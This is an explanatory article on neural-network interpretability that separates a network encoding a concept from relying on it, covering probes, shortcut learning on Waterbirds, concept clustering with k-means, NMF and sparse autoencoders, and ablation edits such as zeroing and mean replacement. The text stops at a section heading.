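# Testing whether a neural network relies on a concept by editing its activations on ordinary data

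## Why encoding a concept is different from relying on it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list that an internal layer computes for a given input is the network's *activation* at that layer, and it often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Nobody decides in advance what these entries should mean, because training only adjusts the network until its final outputs fit the training data.

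Interpretability researchers search a network's activations for *concepts*, properties that a person could describe, such as the water behind a bird, the truth of a statement, or the day of the year in a question. A network *encodes* a concept at a layer if one can recover the concept from the activation there. It *relies* on the concept if changing that encoding, while holding the rest fixed, changes its output. A network can encode a concept without relying on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it, so an auditor cannot conclude that it discriminates from the presence of gender in the activations by itself.

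### A bird classifier that uses the background

Much of the evidence on this difference comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task is called a *shortcut*. Natural photographs contain shortcuts too. Cows mostly stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows there but not on a beach.

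Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and sorted the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Average accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that such a network does learn what a waterbird looks like. Their network had a mean accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. They retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the four groups were equally common, and worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. Since the last layer only weighs the numbers it receives, the information about the bird must already have been in the activation, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

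A harsher version of the experiment used images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. In training, each half predicted the label perfectly. The network relied on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group, where the halves disagreed. For two of the three kinds of lower picture, a simple classifier could still recover the lower half from the network's activations with high accuracy. For the third and hardest kind, photographs of cars and trucks, the classifier did poorly as long as the correlation in training was perfect, so a strong shortcut can sometimes keep a network from learning the intended feature well. That outcome seems to be less common. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used several image and text problems to compare ordinary training with methods designed to resist shortcuts, and found that ordinary training encodes the intended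 features about as well.

### What a probe's success leaves open

The simple classifier in that experiment is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a concept from a network's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. Most probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which amounts to measuring how far the activation extends along one direction. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the concept is *decodable* at that layer.

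Whether a probe can decode a concept depends only on the activation and the probe, so later layers may not use what the probe finds. Fel and colleagues deliberately produced such a case. They trained an image network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, and got a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. They then added a term to the training objective that penalized the output's sensitivity to the background direction in the activation. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured the sensitivity. Under three of the measures, the direction that had revealed the background before training still revealed it almost perfectly afterwards, so that readout alone would not show that the network had stopped relying on the background.

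A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions probes that pick up another property correlated with the target, and probes flexible enough to exploit noise. Correlation is a practical problem for audits, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found with a skin-cancer classifier in *ICON decomposition*. They pasted the image of a microscope lens into melanoma photographs in the audit data only, so the classifier could not have learned it as a shortcut during training. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that linear probing assigned to the lens also rose, even though the classifier had not changed. It reached 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes, compared with about 6% each under an even split.

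Control tasks partly address the problem of overly flexible probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method for language, where researchers assign random labels to words and train the probe to predict them. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise words, so its success on the real concept means less. But even a probe that does well only on the real concept shows only that the concept is present.

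The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also copied tokens from one image's processing into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed to match the first image.

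In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from tokens that lay on a shape. Yet when Huang and Chang copied such a token from an image with two shapes over the same shape's token in an image with one, the prediction changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the prediction. Probes could read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the last layers.

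Part of this follows from the architecture. If the network takes its answer from the summary token, patch tokens late in the network have few layers left in which to affect that answer, whatever they contain. The middle-layer result is more surprising but less tidy, because with three or four shapes, copying tokens moved the prediction towards the source image's count but often did not reach it. The study covers one network, synthetic images and 20 image pairs, but a similar pattern appears in Qwen3-VL-8B, a much larger model that handles images and text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a direction in that model with a very strong effect on behaviour. It identified the type of task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so choosing the most readable direction would have missed it.

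### The calendar-date study

Decodability does not settle whether a network relies on a concept, so the next step is to remove what the probe reads and see whether performance drops. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) did this in *When and How Long?* with language models that answer questions such as how many days there are between 15 March and 22 June. Their main model, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of the questions correctly.

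Fadnavis and colleagues trained a linear probe to place each date on a circle, so that 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. At the layer where they ran the test, the probe explained 98.1% of the variation in the day of the year (R² = 0.981), and its peak R² was 0.996. By the usual standard, the model represents dates almost perfectly. When they subtracted the part of every activation that lay along the probe's directions and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points.

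At the same layer, Fadnavis and colleagues searched for directions that do matter, adjusting a set of four step by step so that removing them would harm the answers as much as possible. Removing this four-dimensional subspace, out of 2,304 dimensions in total, reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The angle between the probe's directions and the damaging ones was about 88 degrees, as expected for two random subspaces in a space of that size. Three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, also lost nearly all their accuracy after the same search and removal.

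The first result is solid, though narrower than it looks. The model must use date information to answer at all, but at this layer it does not need the particular set of directions from which the probe reads the dates. Another finding suggests that the probe's score had little to do with the model's computation. In a different model, Pythia 1.4B, a probe reached an R² of 0.956 before the network had received any training. Different dates produce different activations even in a random network, and a probe can learn to distinguish them.

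The collapse to 0% needs more careful interpretation, because a search for maximum damage will tend to find some. Under the edit, the model no longer began its answers with a number, so the zero may partly reflect a broken answer format rather than a lost date. The evidence on what the subspace contains is mixed, since it lies closest to the model's vectors for month names, but the learned features that align with it at this layer respond to forms of the verb "to be". Removing its four directions did not disable the model generally. The model still solved all 80 addition and all 80 counting problems, although its accuracy on 80 subtraction-like questions fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can do without a readable direction, but weaker evidence about where this model computes durations.

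Some probes do pick up features that the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for true and false statements and split the activation into thousands of learned features. Removing 16 features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for those that mattered mainly to the probe. The model used some of the features this probe read, but the probe's weights alone did not show which.

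### Testing on shifted data, and editing activations instead

The usual test for a shortcut uses only the network's outputs on a *shifted test set*, in which the correlation between cue and label is absent or reversed. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons in images where the shape's position also gave away the class. The network scored very well on ordinary test images, which had the same regularity, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. Shape and position predicted the class equally well in the ordinary images, so scores on those images could not show which one the network used. The Waterbirds test set removes the correlation between bird type and background by placing half of each kind of bird on each background.

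A low score on such a set shows that the model fails when the cue is misleading, but not which internal concept is responsible. A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest might be responding to the trees, the absence of water or the overall colour, or it might have trouble finding the bird in unfamiliar surroundings. To rule out the last explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues needed another dataset, with the birds on plain grey. A network whose training images had never shown a bird on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% in the worst group of the ordinary shifted set and 94% on grey, so it could recognise the birds but misclassified many of them because of the backgrounds.

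Testing reliance by removing a cue requires matched data without it, which can be hard to produce. Waterbirds is convenient because its images are composites, so anyone with the cut-outs can paste a bird onto a different background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a matched copy that lacked the cue, and had to discard pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left visible traces. Clean copies are harder to make for chest X-rays or job applications, and an auditor who does not yet suspect a particular cue will not know which copies to make. Even successful removal may not be neutral. In the two-halves experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blacking out the upper digit leaves an image that resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network can therefore still use the top half when it is blank.

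The alternative is to leave the inputs alone and edit the activation. The experimenter feeds the network an *in-distribution* input, meaning one from the same distribution as the training data, and stops at a chosen layer. They then change the part of the activation that represents the concept, for instance by setting it to zero, weakening it or replacing it with the same part from another input, and run the remaining layers as usual. A deliberate change like this during the network's computation is called an *intervention*. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the early layers turn an input x into an activation z, and the later layers turn z into an output s(z). The intervention replaces z with an edited z′, and the test compares s(z′) with s(z). If the edit changes only the concept, any difference in the output is due to the model's reliance on that concept.

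This removes the need for special images, but it requires knowing which part of the activation represents the concept, and the edited activation should still resemble one the network could produce on a real input. The result also depends on where the edit is made. Layer by layer, Wang and Lu replaced the part of the activation at a cue's original position in the image with its counterpart from the cue-free copy. This undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in late ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other positions. So if an edit has no effect, the model may not rely on the concept, or the edit may have been made in too late a layer.

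### A model with two signals

An invented model makes the difference between encoding and reliance exact. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The core signal c, which plays the part of the bird, is +1 or −1 and matches y in 80% of examples. The cue a, which plays the part of the background, is 1 or 0. A value of 1 points to the class +1 and a value of 0 to the class −1, and the cue points to the right class in 90% of examples. Within each class, c and a are independent. The model's activation contains both signals, and its prediction is the sign of

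c + 4a − 2.

There are only four possible cases:

| a | c | Score | Prediction | Share of examples with y = +1 | Share of examples with y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 3 | +1 | 72% | 2% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 18% | 8% |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 8% | 18% |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2% | 72% |

The model predicts +1 when a is 1 and −1 when a is 0. Because it always follows the cue, it is right on 90% of ordinary examples. On a shifted test set where a is unrelated to y, it is right half the time.

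A probe would predict c perfectly, since the activation contains c directly. Yet switching c between +1 and −1 never changes a prediction, because the score only moves between 3 and 1 or between −1 and −3, without crossing zero. Whether this counts as reliance depends on which output one measures. Wang and Lu measure the score for the predicted class, because a cue can have a substantial influence without being able to change the label. By that measure the two-signal model relies on c to some degree, although its predictions and accuracy do not depend on c at all.

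A second model that used only c would score 80% on both ordinary data and the shifted set. Training for accuracy would still favour the shortcut model. When the two signals disagree on ordinary data, the cue is right in 18% of all examples and the core signal in 8%, so following the cue is the best available rule until the correlation breaks. The shortcut model scores 10 points higher than the second model on an ordinary test set and 30 points lower on the shifted one.

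## How activations are grouped into concept clusters

In the two-signal model, the cue has its own variable, so it is obvious what to edit. A trained network has no entry labelled "background", so researchers first have to decide which part of the activation to treat as the concept. If they have no labelled examples for training a probe, they usually look for groups in the activations themselves. They call these groups *concept clusters*, but they use the term for groups of quite different things.

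### What a cluster can contain

One option is to cluster whole examples. Each image or text contributes one activation vector, and examples with similar vectors form a cluster, such as all the photographs with water in them. This cluster is a list of examples, so a researcher cannot switch it off directly in the network. To make an edit, the researcher must first turn the list into a direction, such as the difference between the average activation inside the cluster and the average outside it. The edit then shifts the activation of the example as a whole. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) instead clusters possible continuations of a text, estimates how much each of a language model's internal features contributes to one representative continuation, and uses these estimates to choose which features to scale.

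Researchers can also cluster the vectors of single image patches or words. A cluster might contain patches of rippled water from thousands of photographs. In a photograph of a bird on water, researchers can then edit the activations at the water patches without changing those at the bird's patches. This works best in early layers because, as Wang and Lu found, a cue's influence spreads to other positions in later layers.

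Researchers can instead group parts of the network that become active together. These parts may be neurons (single entries of the activation) or learned features (directions found by the methods described below). An edit then changes the same neurons or features on every input. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such groups in Gemma 2 2B, the main model of the calendar-date study. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths rose and fell together over the words of a prompt (a correlation above 0.9), and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of words in general text. Each connected set that remained was a cluster. The main cluster for China was the same in questions about the country's capital and its currency. This cluster runs through many layers, so editing it changes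 the activation in all of them.

### k-means on four patches

The simplest clustering method is *k-means*. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centres that give a small total squared distance between each activation and its nearest centre. It assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

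Suppose that activations have only two entries. Two patches show water, W1 = (6, 2) and W2 = (4, 2), and two show feathers, F1 = (1, 4) and F2 = (1, 6). With K = 2, suppose the algorithm happens to start with its centres on the two water patches. Both feather patches are closer to W2 than to W1, so the first clusters are W1 alone and W2 with F1 and F2. The centres move to the averages of these clusters, (6, 2) and (2, 4), and the algorithm measures the distances again:

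| Patch | Activation | Squared distance to (6, 2) | Squared distance to (2, 4) | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (6, 2) | 0 | 20 | first |
| W2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 8 | first |
| F1 | (1, 4) | 29 | 1 | second |
| F2 | (1, 6) | 41 | 5 | second |

W2 changes cluster, and the centres move to (5, 2) and (1, 5). Every patch is now nearest to its own centre, at a squared distance of 1, so the algorithm stops. The total squared distance has fallen from 14 to 4.

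The algorithm uses only the numbers, so a person has to look at the patches and name the clusters "water" and "feathers". The result depends on the starting centres, so researchers usually run k-means several times and keep the best run. It also depends on K. With K = 3, the best solution splits one of the two pairs, although the patches show only two things.

### Strengths, directions and a remainder

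k-means puts each activation in exactly one cluster, which is awkward for a patch that shows a wing over water. Suppose its activation is (6, 7), the sum of the two centres (5, 2) and (1, 5). It lies slightly closer to the water centre, so k-means assigns it to water and ignores the feathers.

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) lets an activation contain several concepts at once. It stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries, U and V, whose product UVᵀ is close to A. The columns of V are concept directions, and each row of U lists how strongly one activation uses each of them. Because concepts can add to one another but not cancel, NMF tends to find parts of objects. If its directions were (5, 2) and (1, 5), it would give the wing-over-water patch a strength of 1 for each. Standard NMF needs activations without negative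 entries, which rules out many transformers. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) also note in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that NMF has to solve an optimisation problem to find the strengths for each new image.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to describe each activation with a few features from a large set. If h is the activation, it computes

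a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The first step gives every feature a strength, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. The second step multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. The set often has thousands of features, far more than the activation has entries, but only a few are active on a given input.

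Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all three methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Each of them writes an activation as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + r = Σ aₖvₖ + r,

where aₖ is the strength of concept k, vₖ is its direction, and r is the remainder that the concepts do not explain. (An SAE also has the constant b_dec, which one can count as part of r.) In k-means, one strength is 1, the others are 0, and the directions are the centres. In NMF, strengths and directions cannot be negative. In an SAE, a formula computes the strengths and only a few differ from zero. The contribution of one concept is aₖvₖ, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) states for SAE features, and an edit to the concept changes this term. If a cluster consists of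 several features, its contribution is the sum of their terms.

Edits normally leave the remainder r unchanged because it can be large. On three image networks, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF and 0.66 to 0.84 for k-means, where 0 is perfect. The later layers receive all of h, including the part the concepts don't capture. Rebuilding the activation from the concepts alone would remove r along with the concept under test, and either loss could change the output. In the extreme case of the wing-over-water patch, the remainder under k-means is (6, 7) − (5, 2) = (1, 5), which contains all of the feather information. Removing only the water term leaves (1, 5), but removing r as well leaves (0, 0), which deletes the bird along with the water.

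Keeping r has a drawback too, because any part of the concept that the method failed to capture stays in the remainder, where the edit misses it. Deng and colleagues instead replaced the activation at each layer with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which also removed the remainder. Isolating the effect of the cluster would require comparing such a run with a run on the unedited reconstruction, since the original model differs from the edited run in both the cluster and the remainder.

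The direction for measuring a concept's strength also usually differs from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. If water changes the activation along (5, 2) and feathers change it along (1, 5), the strength of water in an activation (x, y) is (5x − y)/23. An experimenter therefore measures water along (5, −1), which feathers don't affect, but must add or remove it along (5, 2). A probe supplies the measuring direction. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, many earlier studies did not distinguish the two directions and used the measuring direction where the direction of change would have fitted better.

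### Red and blue patches

An experiment with an artificial shortcut shows what clustering can reveal before anyone edits an activation. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) added a coloured patch to small photographs of cats and dogs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. A small image network trained on these photographs correctly classified 96.5% of test images with the same colour pattern. When they randomised the patch colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance.

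Kroeger and Bindschaedler then ran 10,000 images through the network and used k-means to cluster the images at four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. They chose three for the last layer because trials with different numbers kept producing a third group that fitted neither colour rule. The sequence of clusters that an image falls into is its *path*, and almost all images followed one of three:

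| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The purity of a path is the share of its images that belong to its most common class. The average purity, weighted by path size, was 0.96 on the ordinary test images and 0.54 on those with random colours. These figures almost match the accuracies on the two sets, as expected if both the paths and the predictions follow the patch. The fall in purity therefore adds little information beyond the fall in accuracy.

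The patch colours are more informative. Only two images on the first path lacked a blue patch, so at least 50 of its 52 cats had one, and the network grouped those cats with the dogs. Clusters are also easy to misname. Images with other patch colours shared their first three clusters with the red ones and separated from them only in the last layer, so in the earlier layers a cluster that looks like "red patch" is closer to "any patch that is not blue".

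Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their method as correlational rather than causal. The clusters show at which layers the activations separate by colour. The evidence that the network relies on the patch comes instead from changing the images, as with any shifted test set.

### Finding a shortcut without labels for it

Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew what to look for because they had added the patches themselves. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for auditors who don't know which shortcut to look for. Kuhn and colleagues tested it on vision transformers trained for three tasks, each with a known shortcut. In photographs of skin tumours, coloured bandages appeared in 1,000 of the 2,000 benign training images and 10 of the malignant ones. In knee X-rays, a hospital marker appeared on 50%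 of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In photographs of boxes, Chinese watermarks were associated with the class "carton". The team left out Waterbirds because vision transformers already do well on its worst group.

The method first clusters whole images. It averages each image's last-layer patch vectors, compresses the average to 50 numbers and runs k-means with two clusters. To find what the images in a cluster share, it takes the 20 images nearest to each centre and selects the 200 patches that differ most from those of the other cluster. One model captions these patches, and a language model condenses the captions into a suggested shortcut, such as "Chinese writing or characters on the boxes".

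A person can then judge which cluster reflects a shortcut, but the experiments used a score instead. The score is high if one class dominates the cluster and the network, with high confidence, classifies that class correctly and the other incorrectly. The method therefore needs class labels, though nobody has to mark which images contain the shortcut.

The mitigation step changes the input image rather than the activations that the method clustered. It compares each patch of a new image with the patches picked out earlier and removes those that resemble the shortcut before the image enters the transformer's main layers. It then retrains the last layer on the reduced images. Because retraining changes the model, only the effect of removing patches bears on what the original network relied on. In the knee X-rays, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy from 37.3% to 80.0%. The selection of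 patches was also fairly precise. The method removed at least one patch from every X-ray with a marker and from none without one. It did the same to 89.6% of skin images with a bandage and 5.0% of those without.

### Checking a cluster before editing it

Every clustering method returns clusters, whether or not they match anything the network uses. A basic check is to rerun the method with a different random seed, different data or a different number of clusters. k-means does well on such checks. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images, the directions from k-means differed by 0.04 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means identical, and those from NMF by 0.14 to 0.17. When Kuhn and colleagues used three clusters instead of two on the skin images, worst-group accuracy after patch removal was 56.7% instead of 61.0%, a small difference given how much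 the results varied between runs.

SAEs reconstruct activations better than the older methods but are less stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. For an image model, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured an average similarity of about 0.5 between the best-matching features of different runs. Requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations made the SAEs about as stable as the older methods. Stability also depends heavily on the sparsity setting. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds at a setting of 64, about 56% at 128 and almost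 none at 256.

If two runs find different concepts, the same instruction, such as "set concept 12 to zero", becomes two different edits to the activation. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out this problem for interventions in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

The largest study of seed effects suggests that the damage is limited. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features responded mostly to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Although unstable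 features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. An edit to a whole group of related features should therefore depend less on the seed than an edit to a single feature.

Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, but harder to obtain. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compared 510 clusters from a different technique with the features of existing SAEs for a small language model. For 259 of the clusters, about half, an SAE feature was active on at least 80% of the cluster's examples.

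People also look at the examples in a cluster and judge whether they belong together. Kuhn and colleagues manually checked 200 patches selected as typical of the bandage cluster, and all showed bandages, even though the initial clustering of whole skin images was only 76% accurate. In a separate test, 50 participants used the generated descriptions to identify the shortcut and were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. This test was fairly easy because Kuhn and colleagues made sure a correct description was among the options.

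Automatic descriptions can also mislead. Deng and colleagues found that none of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, while some clusters for the word "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland. Even a sensible description is weak evidence by itself, because automatic methods can produce plausible ones for networks with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues note.

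A more active check is to insert an example from the cluster and see whether the unit responds. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) studied neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They collected the 50 image patches that activated each neuron most and sorted them into two to five clusters. One neuron's patches, for example, split into column-like structures and foliage. For ten such neurons, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another from the same cluster, and the neuron's activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to its typical range. Activation fell when the new patch came from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron, and barely changed when they put the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image.

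The result supports the clusters, but patches from the other cluster oddly lowered the activation, even though Gupta and Kumar had chosen them because they strongly activated the same neuron. Their statistical baseline for the clustering is also weak because it rotates all the patch vectors together, which preserves the distances between them and therefore the clusters. The ranking of neurons by score depended heavily on how many patches they collected, with a rank correlation of only about 0.4 between using 40 patches and using 50. The test also swaps parts of images and measures one neuron, so it doesn't show whether the network's prediction depends on that neuron. In practice, zeroing a single neuron may remove two concepts at once.

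Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether the discovered concepts together account for the network's output. They multiplied each concept's strength by its stated importance, added up the results and compared the totals with the network's scores for all classes. They first checked the measure, since random concepts should do worse than real ones. An earlier measure, which trained a small extra network to reconstruct the activation from the concepts, failed this check. Its predictions matched the original network's on 9% of images with perfect concepts but on 97.6% with random ones.

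Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept-discovery methods on an object classifier, with five concepts per class, and found none of them faithful. They measured error on a scale from 0 (identical class probabilities) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best method, an SAE, had an error of 0.195, and CRAFT, a well-known NMF method, had an error of 0.878. CRAFT still predicted the same top class as the network on 90.6% of images, so a method can often match the top class and still have large errors in the class probabilities. For four of the methods, adding concepts barely helped or made at least one error measure worse.

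The scores are low partly because most of these methods find concepts separately for each class, then have to use those concepts to describe images of other classes. Kumar and Ahuja also tested only the final layer, and their measure leaves out the remainder r unless a method counts it as a concept. An edit that keeps r can still be informative when the full set of concepts scores poorly, because the concepts do not need to explain the whole output, but the edited cluster must represent the intended concept.

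## Removing or weakening a cluster: zeroing, mean replacement and scaling

Once researchers have split an activation into concept contributions and a remainder, they can delete one contribution, give it the same value on every input, or make it weaker or stronger, while leaving the rest unchanged. Much of the literature calls the first two kinds of edit *ablation*. The choice of edit can greatly affect the result. The two-signal model follows its cue completely, yet different edits to that cue lead to accuracies of 50%, 80%, 85% or 90%.

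### The edit step by step

Let m be the cluster's contribution to the activation h, the sum of its terms aₖvₖ. The experimenter then takes these steps:

1. Run the network on an ordinary input up to the chosen layer, which gives h.
2. Measure the strengths of the cluster's concepts in h and compute m.
3. Replace h with h′ = h + (s − 1)m, where s is a factor fixed beforehand.
4. Run the remaining layers on h′ and record the output.
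5. Compare it with the unedited output, and repeat for the other inputs in the dataset.

A factor of 1 leaves h unchanged, and a factor of 0 gives h′ = h − m, which is *zeroing*. Other factors *scale* the cluster. Factors between 0 and 1 weaken it, those above 1 strengthen it, and negative ones reverse it. On the wing-over-water patch (6, 7), zeroing the water gives (1, 5), halving it gives (3.5, 6), and doubling it gives (11, 9).

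A transformer has a separate activation for every word or image patch, so the experimenter must choose which positions to edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zeroed features at every position except the first in four language models. In three of the models, between 29% and 37% of these removals had an estimated effect on the answer even though a probe at the final position implied almost no effect. Nearly all the features involved were never active at the final position, so editing only that position would have missed them.

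### What to put in the cluster's place

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value, because the later layers learned their weights while the cluster had its usual values. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a baseline for the network. Zero is common for a sparse autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs, but the later layers have never received it from a cluster whose strength always lies between 5 and 7.

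*Mean replacement* replaces the cluster's contribution, m, with its average over a reference dataset, m̄, so that h′ = h − m + m̄. The cluster's contribution is then the same on every input and carries no information about which input the network is processing. In the four-patch example, the average strength of water is 0.5, so m̄ is (2.5, 1). On the wing-over-water patch, mean replacement has the same result as halving the water. On the feather patch (1, 4), which contains almost no water, halving barely changes the activation, but mean replacement adds water and moves the activation to about (3.3, 4.9).

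*Optimal replacement*, from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), also inserts a constant, m*, but chooses the one that gives the edited network the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Li and Janson compare it with every edit whose inserted value is independent of the input, including zeroing, mean replacement and inserting the value from a randomly drawn example. None of them can produce a lower average loss. For random values, this is because the expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants that might be inserted, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

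The optimal constant carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond what it causes cannot come from lost information. Li and Janson attribute this extra damage to *spoofing*, in which the inserted value gives the later layers false information about the input.

The optimal constant usually has to be found by trial. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), which compares methods for locating the parts of a language model that perform a task, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on separate data every 50 steps, stops if the loss hasn't improved for 150 steps, and keeps the best constant. This procedure needs correct answers, unlike zeroing and mean replacement, and has to be repeated for each part of the network being tested.

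| Edit | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | h − m | What does the network do if the cluster contributes nothing? |
| Mean replacement | h − m + m̄ | What does it do if the cluster is the same on every input? |
| Optimal replacement | h − m + m* | How well can it still do without the cluster's information? |
| Scaling | h + (s − 1)m | How does the output vary as the cluster gets weaker or stronger? |

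### Holding the cue constant in the two-signal model

The two-signal model predicts the sign of c + 4a − 2. The cue a is 1 for half the examples and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.5.

| Edit to the cue | Score | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c + 4a − 2 | follows a | 90% |
| Zeroing | c − 2 | always −1 | 50% |
| Mean replacement | c | follows c | 80% |

Zeroing fails here because a is already 0 when the cue points to the class −1, so setting a to 0 gives the model evidence for that class on every example. The score is then −1 or −3, and c can no longer affect the prediction. An experimenter who saw only the fall to 50% might conclude the model had learned nothing except the cue.

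Mean replacement sets the cue to 0.5, halfway between its two values, where it favours neither class and the model uses only c. With a standard loss, 0.5 is also the optimal constant, because the two classes mirror each other. The 30 points between 80% and 50% are therefore all due to spoofing, while the fall from 90% to 80% is due to losing the cue's information. Mean replacement changes 26% of predictions, 18% from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so the 10-point fall understates how many decisions the cue controlled.

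The result of mean replacement depends on the reference dataset. If the cue were 1 in 20% of the reference examples, m̄ would correspond to a = 0.2. The score would then be c − 1.2, which is always negative, so accuracy would be 50% again. Any constant value of a between 0.25 and 0.75 would have given 80% accuracy, and optimal replacement would have found one.

### Zero and mean replacement on the same components

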